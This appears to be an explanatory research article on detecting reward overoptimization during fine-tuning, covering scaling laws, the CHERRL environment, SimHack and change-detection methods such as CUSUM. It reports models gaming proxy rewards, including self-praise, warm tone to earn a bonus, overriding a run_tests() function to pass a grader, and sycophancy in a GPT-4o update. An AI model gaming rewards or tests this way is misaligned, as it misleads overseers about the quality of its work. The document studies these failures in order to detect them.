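# Cheap internal statistics as early warning of reward overoptimization during fine-tuning

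## Reward overoptimization and the case for a cheap warning

Reward overoptimization occurs when the score that training maximizes keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Developers cannot directly measure what they want, such as how helpful a medical answer is, so they train against a substitute, the proxy reward, and hope that it tracks the true reward closely enough. It usually does up to a point, after which the model raises its score through features that only correlated with quality in the data behind the proxy, such as length, an authoritative tone or agreement with the user. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Overoptimization occurs in both language models and image generators.

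Many authors call overoptimization reward hacking, though that term fits best where a model exploits one specific flaw, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it should pass. Training collapse is a different failure, in which the optimization itself breaks down and the proxy reward drops visibly. Overoptimization leaves the reward curve looking healthy. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to failed training runs, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

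A training run produces many statistics besides the reward, such as how uncertain the model's outputs are, how large its internal activations are, and how much each update changes its parameters. If one of these shifted when the true reward began to fall, developers could stop or inspect the run before any evaluation results were available.

### How training against a proxy works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. From the last hidden state the network computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits, and the softmax formula turns them into probabilities for the next token:

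$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit $z_i$ does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The entropy of the resulting distribution, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how uncertain the next token is. It is zero when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens share it equally, and 11.5 when 100,000 tokens do.

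Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model, and train another copy, the policy. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, a scorer assigns each answer a proxy reward, and an optimizer changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The direction of the change comes from the gradient, a vector of the rates at which the training objective changes with each parameter.

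In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers human annotators will prefer. Other pipelines replace the annotators with an AI judge, or replace the reward model with a program such as a unit test or a checker for mathematical answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these as lossy compressions of what developers want. Even the mathematical checker, which looks objective, gives full marks to a correct answer supported by invented reasoning.

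Two algorithms recur in the experiments. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy in many small steps, using a separate network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. It raises the probability of tokens in answers that earn more than the estimate and lowers it for tokens in answers that earn less. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, no answer has an advantage and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

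Developers often add a brake. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$ over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when policy and reference agree, and its unit is the nat. A divergence of 106 nats on answers of 200 tokens comes to about half a nat per token, which means that the policy typically gives the tokens it writes some 1.7 times the probability that the reference model would.

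PPO implementations subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. Many current runs omit this penalty. *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for Hugging Face's open-source training tool, says that $\beta$ is zero by default because several studies found the term inessential.

### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

People who trained models on human feedback had often seen overoptimization but had rarely measured it, because measuring it takes a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these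 labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the gold score as training proceeded.

They optimized in two ways. One was PPO with the KL penalty switched off. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy: it writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favorite. The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from $n$ alone, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for coefficients fitted to each setting, the curves were

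$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The coefficient $a$ governs the early gains, and $b$ governs the losses that offset them. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted the results of a run up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve is less well justified. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, which cannot be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

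Its peak is easy to find. The derivative is $a - b\log d - b$, which is zero at

$$d^{*} = e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

With invented coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the peak lies at $d \approx 10.3$, a KL divergence of about 106 nats. Because of the exponential, small changes in $b$ move the peak a long way. Lowering $b$ to 0.25 moves it to about 403 nats, and raising $b$ to 0.35 moves it to about 41.

The decline after the peak is more regular. Substituting $d = c\,d^{*}$ into the formula gives $R = c\,(1 - \log c)\,R(d^{*})$, which doesn't depend on either coefficient. A policy has lost 2% of its best gain at 1.2 times the peak distance, 11% at 1.5 times, 39% at 2 times, and all of it at $e$ times. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If both patterns hold,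 a run that peaks at step 1,000 is barely worse at step 1,200 and much worse at step 2,000. An alarm can therefore be useful even if it comes after the peak, because most of the damage happens well after it.

Some of their other results bear on what an alarm could achieve. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold curve peaked later and higher. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty made the policy stop earlier along the same gold curve without raising the curve. In that setting, stopping training at the right time would have achieved as much true reward as the penalty did, though the researchers warn that the result may depend on their hyperparameters.

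The gold model is a stand-in, and Gao and colleagues say their set-up's main limitation is that it cannot show any gap between what labelers mark as better and what people want. The rise and fall has held up in other experiments, however. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced it qualitatively with open models. They also ran experiments with a quarter of the preference labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a version without a gold model. Researchers split one preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model no longer carried over to the other.

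*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a recent case from training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks. On medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising, to 72%, while the gold score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. On a parallel set of science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

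An imperfect proxy does not have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly, so picking the best of $n$ answers by its score cannot systematically lower the true reward. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for noise. When the true reward and an independent error are both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score always raises the true reward, though by less than the proxy score indicates. The true reward falls only if the error grows in the region toward which optimization pushes the policy. A developer therefore cannot assume that the true reward will fall in a given run, or tell from the number of steps when it will.

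### Why evaluators notice late

Measuring the true reward is the expensive part of a working pipeline, although it was almost free in the gold-model experiments. Human annotators agree with one another on only about 60 to 75% of comparisons, according to figures cited by Coste and colleagues, so a reliable preference rate takes many labels. Strong models are cheaper judges, but the expense still adds up. In an extreme case, Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours of computation on A100 graphics processors to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with the proxy and gold models.

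Evaluators save effort by testing few samples. Verma mentions a comparison on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the gold score fell by three points. If each answer were simply right or wrong and evaluators drew fresh questions at each checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints' scores would have a standard error of about 11 points with 36 questions and 3 points with 500. Evaluators would need about 1,900 questions at each checkpoint for a three-point fall to equal two standard errors. Reusing the same questions lowers that number, but a small early decline remains hard to detect.

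They also test rarely to save resources. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing platform that halts a fine-tuning run after two consecutive drops in its evaluation score. The rule saved 24% of the planned computation when evaluations came after every 5% of a run, but less than 1% when they came after every 30%. Savings fell because a run that peaks a little past the halfway mark and is evaluated at 30, 60 and 90% of its length shows its first drop at 90%, too late for a second.

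The same simulation supplies a good argument against cheap statistics. At the default interval of 15%, the evaluation rule caught 99% of the overoptimizing runs and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that more frequent evaluation can save more than it costs. Anyone who proposes monitoring entropy or activation norms has to explain why the money would not be better spent on more evaluations. Part of the answer is that the simulated evaluation score is the run's true quality plus random noise, whereas real evaluations can also measure the wrong thing.

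That happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released a GPT-4o update whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became conspicuously sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, four days after starting to release it. The report contains no training curves, so outsiders can't tell whether an internal statistic would have moved. Such a statistic would be most valuable in cases like this one, because it might reveal a flaw that nobody had thought to test for.

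### What makes a statistic cheap

A cheap statistic is a single number per training step, computed from the forward and backward passes that training already runs, without labels from people or a stronger model. Hugging Face's trainer already logs several, including the average entropy of the policy's token predictions, the length of its answers, the fraction of tokens that hit the clipping limit, and the share of prompts on which all answers earn the same reward. The norm of a hidden state or gradient takes little more computation, since the values are already in memory and the trainer only has to sum them.

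The KL divergence is a borderline case because it requires the reference model's probabilities for every sampled token, which means an extra forward pass through a second model. A run with a KL penalty already makes that pass, so computing the statistic doesn't require another. If there is no penalty, the run skips the pass, and Hugging Face's trainer leaves the divergence out of its log.

Other detectors have more overhead. In their survey, Wang and colleagues rate stress tests that alter the policy's answers and score them again as medium in overhead, and monitors that decode a model's internal activations while it reasons as high. They rate tracking the KL divergence and tracking energy loss, a difference between hidden-state norms, as low. A detector with more overhead may well be the better one. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026)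 trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests and used direct probes to measure how well each model could judge which answers the tests would accept and where that departed from correctness. The probe score forecast later hacking when visible hacking was still rare. Someone has to design and run these probes as additional tests, so they fall outside the cheap class.

### The argument and its five premises

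Suppose a developer wants to set an alarm on one internal statistic that takes little compute, and to act on that alarm in a run that nobody has evaluated yet. This plan is sound only if all of the following are true.

1. Sensitivity: the statistic changes when continued training makes the true reward stall or fall.
2. Lead time: it changes early enough, before ordinary evaluation would show the harm, for someone to act.
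3. Specificity: it does not change in the same way when the model is learning something useful.
4. Detectability: some threshold picks the change out of step-to-step noise with a tolerable number of false alarms.
5. Transfer: a threshold chosen on past runs also works on new ones.

The statistic lacks sensitivity if it stays within its earlier range while the gold reward drops. This is possible in principle, because a single number leaves out most of what happens inside a model. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behavior substantially while barely raising the KL divergence, and that a change unrelated to the reward can raise the divergence without changing the proxy or gold reward. A single run in which the statistic rises as the gold reward falls is weak evidence, since many quantities drift in one direction throughout training. Comparing runs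 that overoptimize with runs that do not provides better evidence.

A statistic that moves with the evaluation score, or after it, has no lead time. The size of the lead also depends on how often evaluators check the score and on the rule for dating the onset of overoptimization, and the choice of rule alone can change the result. The probes of Beigi and colleagues give some reason for optimism because they show that a measurable change inside a model can precede visible hacking, but entropy or a norm may not reflect that change. If the statistic has no lead time but the other premises hold, it would still be useful as a low-compute substitute for some evaluations, but not as a warning.

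Measuring a detector's specificity requires healthy runs, and many published plots include none. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues did include them. One of the competing detectors in it stopped a run when the training loss leveled off. It caught 38.3% of the overoptimizing runs but also fired on 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that a run is overoptimizing by only about 1.55. These figures come from simulated curves and are illustrative, but the weakness is general, because a policy that learns a task well also grows more confident and moves away from its reference model.

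Detectability, unlike specificity, concerns noise rather than trends. It fails if every threshold low enough to give useful notice also produces more false alarms than developers will tolerate. A rule that gives a false alarm on one quiet step in a thousand will give three on average over 3,000 steps, the length of most of the PPO runs in Coste and colleagues. A team that applies this rule to ten statistics should expect thirty. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also delays the true one, which shortens the lead time.

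Transfer looks like the hardest premise to satisfy. It fails if a threshold that works on one model, reward or dataset misses the turn on another, or fires constantly. The worked example above already hints at trouble: a modest change in $b$ moved the peak from 41 nats to 403, and $b$ varies with the size of the reward model. The amount of preference data matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain in true reward is at most

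$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of preference comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a budget of roughly $\log(pM)$ there is nothing left to gain and the risk of overoptimization begins. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises that limit by about 6 nats. They tested the law with best-of-n sampling and with a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy. PPO uses up far more KL for the same gain, so their figures in nats do not carry over to it, but the dependence on data probably does.

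Results on reward hacking support the same conclusion. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before a run starts, when hacking will take over. It finds that the initial policy is not enough to predict this, because several parts of the training recipe change the outcome. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the onset varied widely with the kind of bias planted in the reward. Even the meaning of a statistic can differ between runs. *DeepSeek-R1* periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so a KL divergence of 20 nats measured drift since the last replacement, not since the start of training.

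A threshold can also stop working if developers add the statistic to the training loss as a penalty. Wang and colleagues caution that the statistic then comes under the same optimization pressure as the reward, and the policy may learn to keep it in its normal range while still exploiting the reward. A threshold set from runs where developers only monitored the statistic then no longer applies.

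## Deciding when overoptimization began

Whether a warning is early depends on when overoptimization began, and researchers date that onset in different ways. In their coding experiment, Beigi and colleagues count an answer as a hack if it passes at least 80% of the exploitable tests but scores below 10% on the complete ones. They date the onset to the point where hacks make up at least a quarter of answers for two evaluations in a row, which happened near step 164. Their probe score crossed its warning threshold near step 124, about 40 steps earlier. But the model's pass rate on the complete tests had peaked near step 100, so the warning came about 24 steps late if the onset is dated to that peak.

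A developer can reasonably date the start of overoptimization to step 100 if the goal is to keep the best checkpoint, or to step 164 if the goal is to catch blatant cheating. During the transition to open hacking, the model wrote more answers that passed the exploitable tests but only some of the complete tests. Such answers can lower the true reward without counting as hacks.

### Four rules for dating the onset

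The most direct rule dates the onset to the step where the true reward peaks. This requires frequent measurements of the true reward, and even then the peak is hard to locate because it is flat. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, a policy at $c$ times the peak distance has a fraction $c\,(1-\log c)$ of the maximum gain, which is above 99% for every $c$ from 0.87 to 1.14. If distance grows in proportion to steps, a run that peaks at step 1,000 spends about 270 steps within 1% of its maximum gain, and small evaluation errors could put the measured peak at almost any of them. Every run also has a highest score, so the rule finds an onset even in a healthy run unless it also requires the reward to fall by some minimum amount afterwards.

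Another rule looks for the first widening of the gap between proxy and true reward. The trouble is that the gap can widen from the start without any harm. In Gao and colleagues' case of a normally distributed true reward $X$ and independent normal noise $Z$, each extra point of proxy reward brings an expected gain in true reward of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, the true reward rises by half a point for every point of proxy reward, so the gap grows steadily even while the model improves. In one set of experiments, a KL penalty also widened the gap at a given divergence without changing the gold score. To be usable, this rule therefore needs a minimum gap size and both rewards on a common scale.

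Researchers who know the flaw can instead date the start of overoptimization to when a given share of outputs exploits it. Beigi and colleagues used 25%, and *SimHack* uses 50%. The research group EleutherAI used 10% in a study of early indicators of reward hacking, and says it chose the figure arbitrarily. Counting works only for known exploits, and how common an exploit is may not reflect how much harm it does.

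The remaining rule dates overoptimization from the first failed evaluation, for instance the second consecutive decline that Zhang and colleagues wait for. Lead time is counted to this date, which depends heavily on the evaluation schedule, so researchers can make any statistic look earlier by evaluating less often. Suppose the true reward peaks at step 1,000, an alarm sounds at step 1,100, and the evaluations have no noise. If evaluators test every 200 steps, they see the second decline at step 1,400 and the alarm has a lead of 300 steps. If they test every 50 steps, they see it at step 1,100 and the alarm has no lead.

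### CHERRL, an environment with a known flaw

In most real runs nobody knows exactly what the flaw is, so nobody can date its exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this with CHERRL, a training environment in which researchers plant the flaw themselves. A clean judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a biased judge adds a bonus if the answer shows one chosen feature:

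$$J_{\text{proxy}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers track the clean score separately. Two researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and the clean judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which consists of medical questions. In separate runs on each dataset, they gave a bonus for one of four features: particular words, a warm closing tone, a fixed format, or self-praise, such as a final note that the answer meets every requirement. Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings, all except the tone bonus on VerInstruct and the format bonus on HealthBench. The researchers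 suspect that the model rarely produced the rewarded feature in those two settings and so had little chance to discover the bonus, and that longer training might have led to hacking there too.

The researchers date onset to the first step at which the mean gap between proxy and clean score reaches one threshold and the share of answers showing the feature, among those with a proxy score of at least 0.99, reaches another. They average both measures over five steps. They applied 12 pairs of thresholds, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15, 20, 25 and 30%. They used the most frequent of the 12 resulting onset steps as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval.

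| Dataset and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Reference onset (step) | Interval | Best agent's date | Step-wise monitor's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | no alarm |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | no alarm |
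| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

Both halves of this rule measure how far the exploit has spread, not whether the clean score has fallen. The proxy is the clean score plus 0.5 for every answer with the feature, so a mean gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers earned the bonus. The eventual harm varied. The self-praise run on HealthBench ended with a benchmark score of 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with no bonus. The runs that rewarded words and tone ended at 44.4 and 43.2, worse than clean training but slightly better than the original model.

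The choice of thresholds matters little when an exploit spreads quickly. In the HealthBench run that rewarded words, the share of outputs with the feature rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, and all 12 dates fall within 4 steps. In the VerInstruct format run, the share took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and the dates span 142 steps. An alarm at step 350 of that run would come 49 steps after the reference onset but 93 steps before the latest of the 12 dates. The format may have spread slowly because it was hard to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for it directly, the model succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

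The onsets range from step 68 to step 478, and the researchers explain their order with an odds ratio. Call an answer good if its clean score exceeds 0.5 and poor otherwise. Let $p$ be the share of good answers that show the feature, and $q$ the share of poor answers that do. Over the first 60 steps of each run they computed

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. Training then reinforces the feature along with whatever made those answers good, so the policy learns to exploit the bonus sooner. For self-praise the ratio was close to 0.5, so training on the clean score discouraged the feature, and the policy took far longer to learn to exploit the bonus.

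Within each dataset, runs with higher odds ratios have earlier onsets, without exception. The match is looser across the two datasets, since the VerInstruct run that rewarded words has the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset. The ratio also depends on the window over which it is measured. Over the first 30 steps, it is 1.01 for format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for words on HealthBench, although hacking began 210 steps earlier in the HealthBench run. The explanation is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it. Raising the size of the bonus, $\alpha$, from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset for words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70. A warning rule tied to a particular step would therefore not carry over to a different bonus size, even with the same model, data and exploit.

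### Finding the onset in training logs

The CHERRL team also tested whether a detector could find these onsets without access to the clean score or the bonus. The detectors were given only what an ordinary training log would contain, mainly prompts, answers and step numbers, and most also received the proxy scores. The team's own detector is a language model agent with tools for reading the log and running code. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a possible exploit, measures how often it appears at different steps, and uses those measurements to narrow down the onset.

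The best version of the agent had errors totaling 120 steps over the six runs. The slow format run accounted for 82 of these, though the agent's estimate for that run still fell inside the reference interval. General-purpose coding agents working from the same logs had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. The simplest detectors, step-wise monitors, judged three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and could not compare one step with another. They missed overoptimization in three of the six runs, all on HealthBench, and access to the proxy score did not help. A friendly closing line, for example, looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in most answers. The useful evidence lay in the trend, which is somewhat encouraging for monitoring a statistic over time.

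However, these detectors dated the onset in hindsight. The agent read the complete log, including the part after the onset, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how soon it could have raised an alarm during training. The published results also cover only the six hacked runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown and some of the errors are hard to interpret. In the VerInstruct self-praise run, for example, the step-wise monitor fired 146 steps before the reference onset. It may have detected the first traces of the exploit, or it may fire just as often on healthy runs.

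The agent is still a serious alternative to internal statistics because it cost only about five cents per run. Starting it afresh at 50 points during training would cost roughly $2.30. The experiment did not test the agent on unfinished logs, but if it worked equally well on them, an internal statistic would have almost no cost advantage.

### How much the onset varies between identical runs

CHERRL's main results come from one run per setting, so they cannot show how much the onset varies with the random seed. *SimHack*, from researchers at the University of Illinois and Google, has the data to measure this, with 325 GRPO runs on programming problems across 33 training recipes and two sizes of Qwen3 model. In most runs, the model could exploit the grader by writing its own version of run_tests(), a function the prompt mentioned but did not show. *SimHack* defines the onset as the first step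 at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

To predict this step, the simulator gives each programming problem three probabilities: for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It learned from ten runs of the smaller model how the outcomes on some problems shift the probabilities on all the others. It then simulated each new recipe 100 times, starting from answers the larger model wrote before any training.

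For the test, the researchers trained the larger model ten times on each of eight recipes. They repeatedly split each set of ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. Predictions from five real runs were off by 23.5% on average, while the simulator's were off by 11.3%. The 23.5% error is more striking because the runs in both halves followed the same recipe. For one recipe, which put the problems most prone to hacking last, the average error was 44.5%. Single runs also vary more than these medians do. If onsets follow a normal distribution, an average difference of 23.5% between medians of five implies that single runs have a standard deviation of nearly 40% of the typical onset. For a recipe where hacking usually starts at step 200, that is almost 80 steps, twice the lead that Beigi and colleagues measured.

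The true spread may be larger. One of the eight recipes, with a low learning rate, shows an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because its runs never reached the 50% mark. In such cases, *SimHack* assigns the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors rise to 26.9% for the five real runs and 12.9% for the simulator. Using the final step is reasonable for ranking recipes but unsuitable for measuring lead time, because any false alarm in a healthy run would come before the final step and count as an early warning.

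The random seed can affect how a run turns out as well as when overoptimization begins. *HackTrace* (2026), a study of hacking in code generation, lists ten seeds of a run with no penalty against hacking. Seven hacked, passing at least 90% of the visible tests but fully solving under 2% of the problems. Two collapsed and passed nothing, and one remained honest. Someone who trained only two of the ten models could have seen two hacks, a hack and a collapse, or a hack and an honest model, and might have drawn a different conclusion about a warning statistic in each case.

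### The minimum test of a warning statistic

Comparing one clean run with one hacked run cannot establish a warning statistic's lead time, although researchers often plot the two and point to where the curves separate. A statistic that drifts steadily upward passes every level at some step, so researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the curves can get almost any lead they like. The separation itself is also weak evidence, because a statistic unrelated to hacking has an even chance of being higher in the hacked run, and about five in ten such statistics will be.

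More runs quickly reduce the role of luck. With five hacked and five healthy runs, an unrelated statistic would rank all the hacked ones higher only one time in 252. But the runs have to be comparable. EleutherAI tested whether an estimate of how likely a model is to use a given exploit, taken from the first few checkpoints, could predict which exploits the model would learn. The estimate correctly separated all six exploits that emerged from the ten that did not. However, most of the ten came from models trained on data without exploits, and EleutherAI warns that the task mainly required telling those models apart from one trained to exploit.

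Including only hacked runs is no better. Ecologists met this problem when they looked for warning signs in the records of lakes and reefs that had collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that had collapsed by chance, with no approaching tipping point to detect. Common warning statistics still gave an elevated rate of false positives, because choosing cases that had collapsed biased the sample. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that even in a favorable simulation, variance, a standard warning statistic, had a 49% false-alarm rate when the alarm threshold was set to catch 90% of the transitions.

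A minimum test therefore needs many seeds and both hacked and healthy runs. Collapsed runs belong in a separate group, since a statistic that reacts to collapse may not react to overoptimization. The healthy runs should last as long as the hacked ones and involve real learning. Researchers can produce such runs in CHERRL by setting the bonus to zero, and the model trained that way on HealthBench improved by 4.6 points. The number of healthy runs limits how precisely the false-alarm rate can be estimated. If a detector raises no alarm on two healthy runs, its false-alarm rate per run could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to 26% with ten such runs and about 10% with thirty.

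Researchers should fix the onset rule, the threshold and the direction of the expected change on one set of runs, then apply them unchanged to another. Beigi and colleagues call their threshold of 0.35 "descriptive". They report that nearby values give the same ordering, but they did not test the threshold on fresh runs. The detector may use only data available at the time of the alarm, which rules out averages that include later steps. Researchers have to measure lead time between the alarm and the onset in the same run, because onsets differ too much between runs. They should also report how much lead time varies across seeds and how many onsets the detector missed. Where the true reward is available, it is worth calculating lead time from its peak as well as from the spread of the exploit.

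The statistic also has to beat simpler predictors. One is an alarm that always goes off at the step where earlier runs began to hack. Another is the current rate of visible hacking, which Beigi and colleagues compared with their probe. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, those with a high probe score had a hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. Checkpoints with a hack rate of 15 to 30% but a low probe score reached only 25%. An internal statistic that beat both predictors on new runs would give developers information they could not get from the step count and the visible outputs.

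## Detecting a change in a noisy training series

Distinguishing a real shift from step-to-step noise is a problem statisticians call quickest change detection. It grew out of quality control in factories, and its main results give the shortest delay any alarm can achieve for a given false alarm rate. These results apply only to detectability, the fourth of the five premises, because a detector can establish that entropy has fallen but not whether the fall is harmful.

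### Change points, false alarms and delay

A monitor receives one number per training step, $x_1, x_2, \dots$ The numbers come from a distribution with density $f_0$ up to an unknown step $\nu$, the change point, and from a different distribution with density $f_1$ after it. The basic theory assumes that both densities are known, that the numbers are independent, and that the change is sudden and permanent. An alarm rule declares a change at a step $T$, chosen using only the numbers received up to that step.

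The average run length is the mean alarm time $T$ when nothing ever changes, so a longer one means fewer false alarms. If a change happens at time $\nu$ and the alarm comes after it, the detection delay is $T - \nu$. This delay depends on when the change happens and on the noise just before it, so Gary Lorden measured the mean delay for the worst change point and the worst preceding data. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, calls this measure pessimistic. Pollak's later measure also uses the worst change point but averages over the preceding data.

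### How CUSUM works

The oldest rule, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single reading passes a limit. It ignores all earlier readings, which makes it slow to catch small shifts. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead, in a scheme now called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. The evidence in one reading is its log-likelihood ratio:

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

The log-likelihood ratio is positive for readings that are more probable after the change than before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that its average is negative before the change and positive afterwards. A running total of the ratios therefore drifts down and then turns upward, and the detector looks for that turn.

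If the change came just after step $j$, the evidence for it is the sum of $\ell(x_i)$ from step $j+1$ to the present. Nobody knows $j$, so CUSUM uses the starting point that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. Finding it takes no search, because the best sum at one step follows from the best sum at the step before:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\right)$$

Now take a standardized statistic, with its healthy mean subtracted and the result divided by its healthy standard deviation. If the readings are normally distributed and their mean rises from 0 to $\delta$, then $\ell(x) = \delta\,(x - \delta/2)$. Dividing everything by $\delta$ gives the usual form:

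$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n - k\right), \qquad k = \delta/2$$

The alarm sounds when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is half the shift the developer wants to detect. Readings above $k$ raise the sum and readings below $k$ lower it. With $k = 0.5$, the readings 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.8 produce sums of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 1.8. To detect a fall, the developer reverses the sign of the readings.

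### The shortest possible delay

Page wanted a scheme that was easy to use, and the proof that it was also the best came later. In 1971 Lorden showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the minimum as the required average run length grows. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM attains the minimum exactly, for any average run length, as *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) recounts. For a long average run length $\gamma$, the minimum is approximately

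$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}$$

The denominator is the KL divergence between two distributions of the monitored statistic, not between the policy and the reference model. It measures how much evidence of the change each reading provides on average. For normal data whose mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, it equals $\delta^2/2$ nats.

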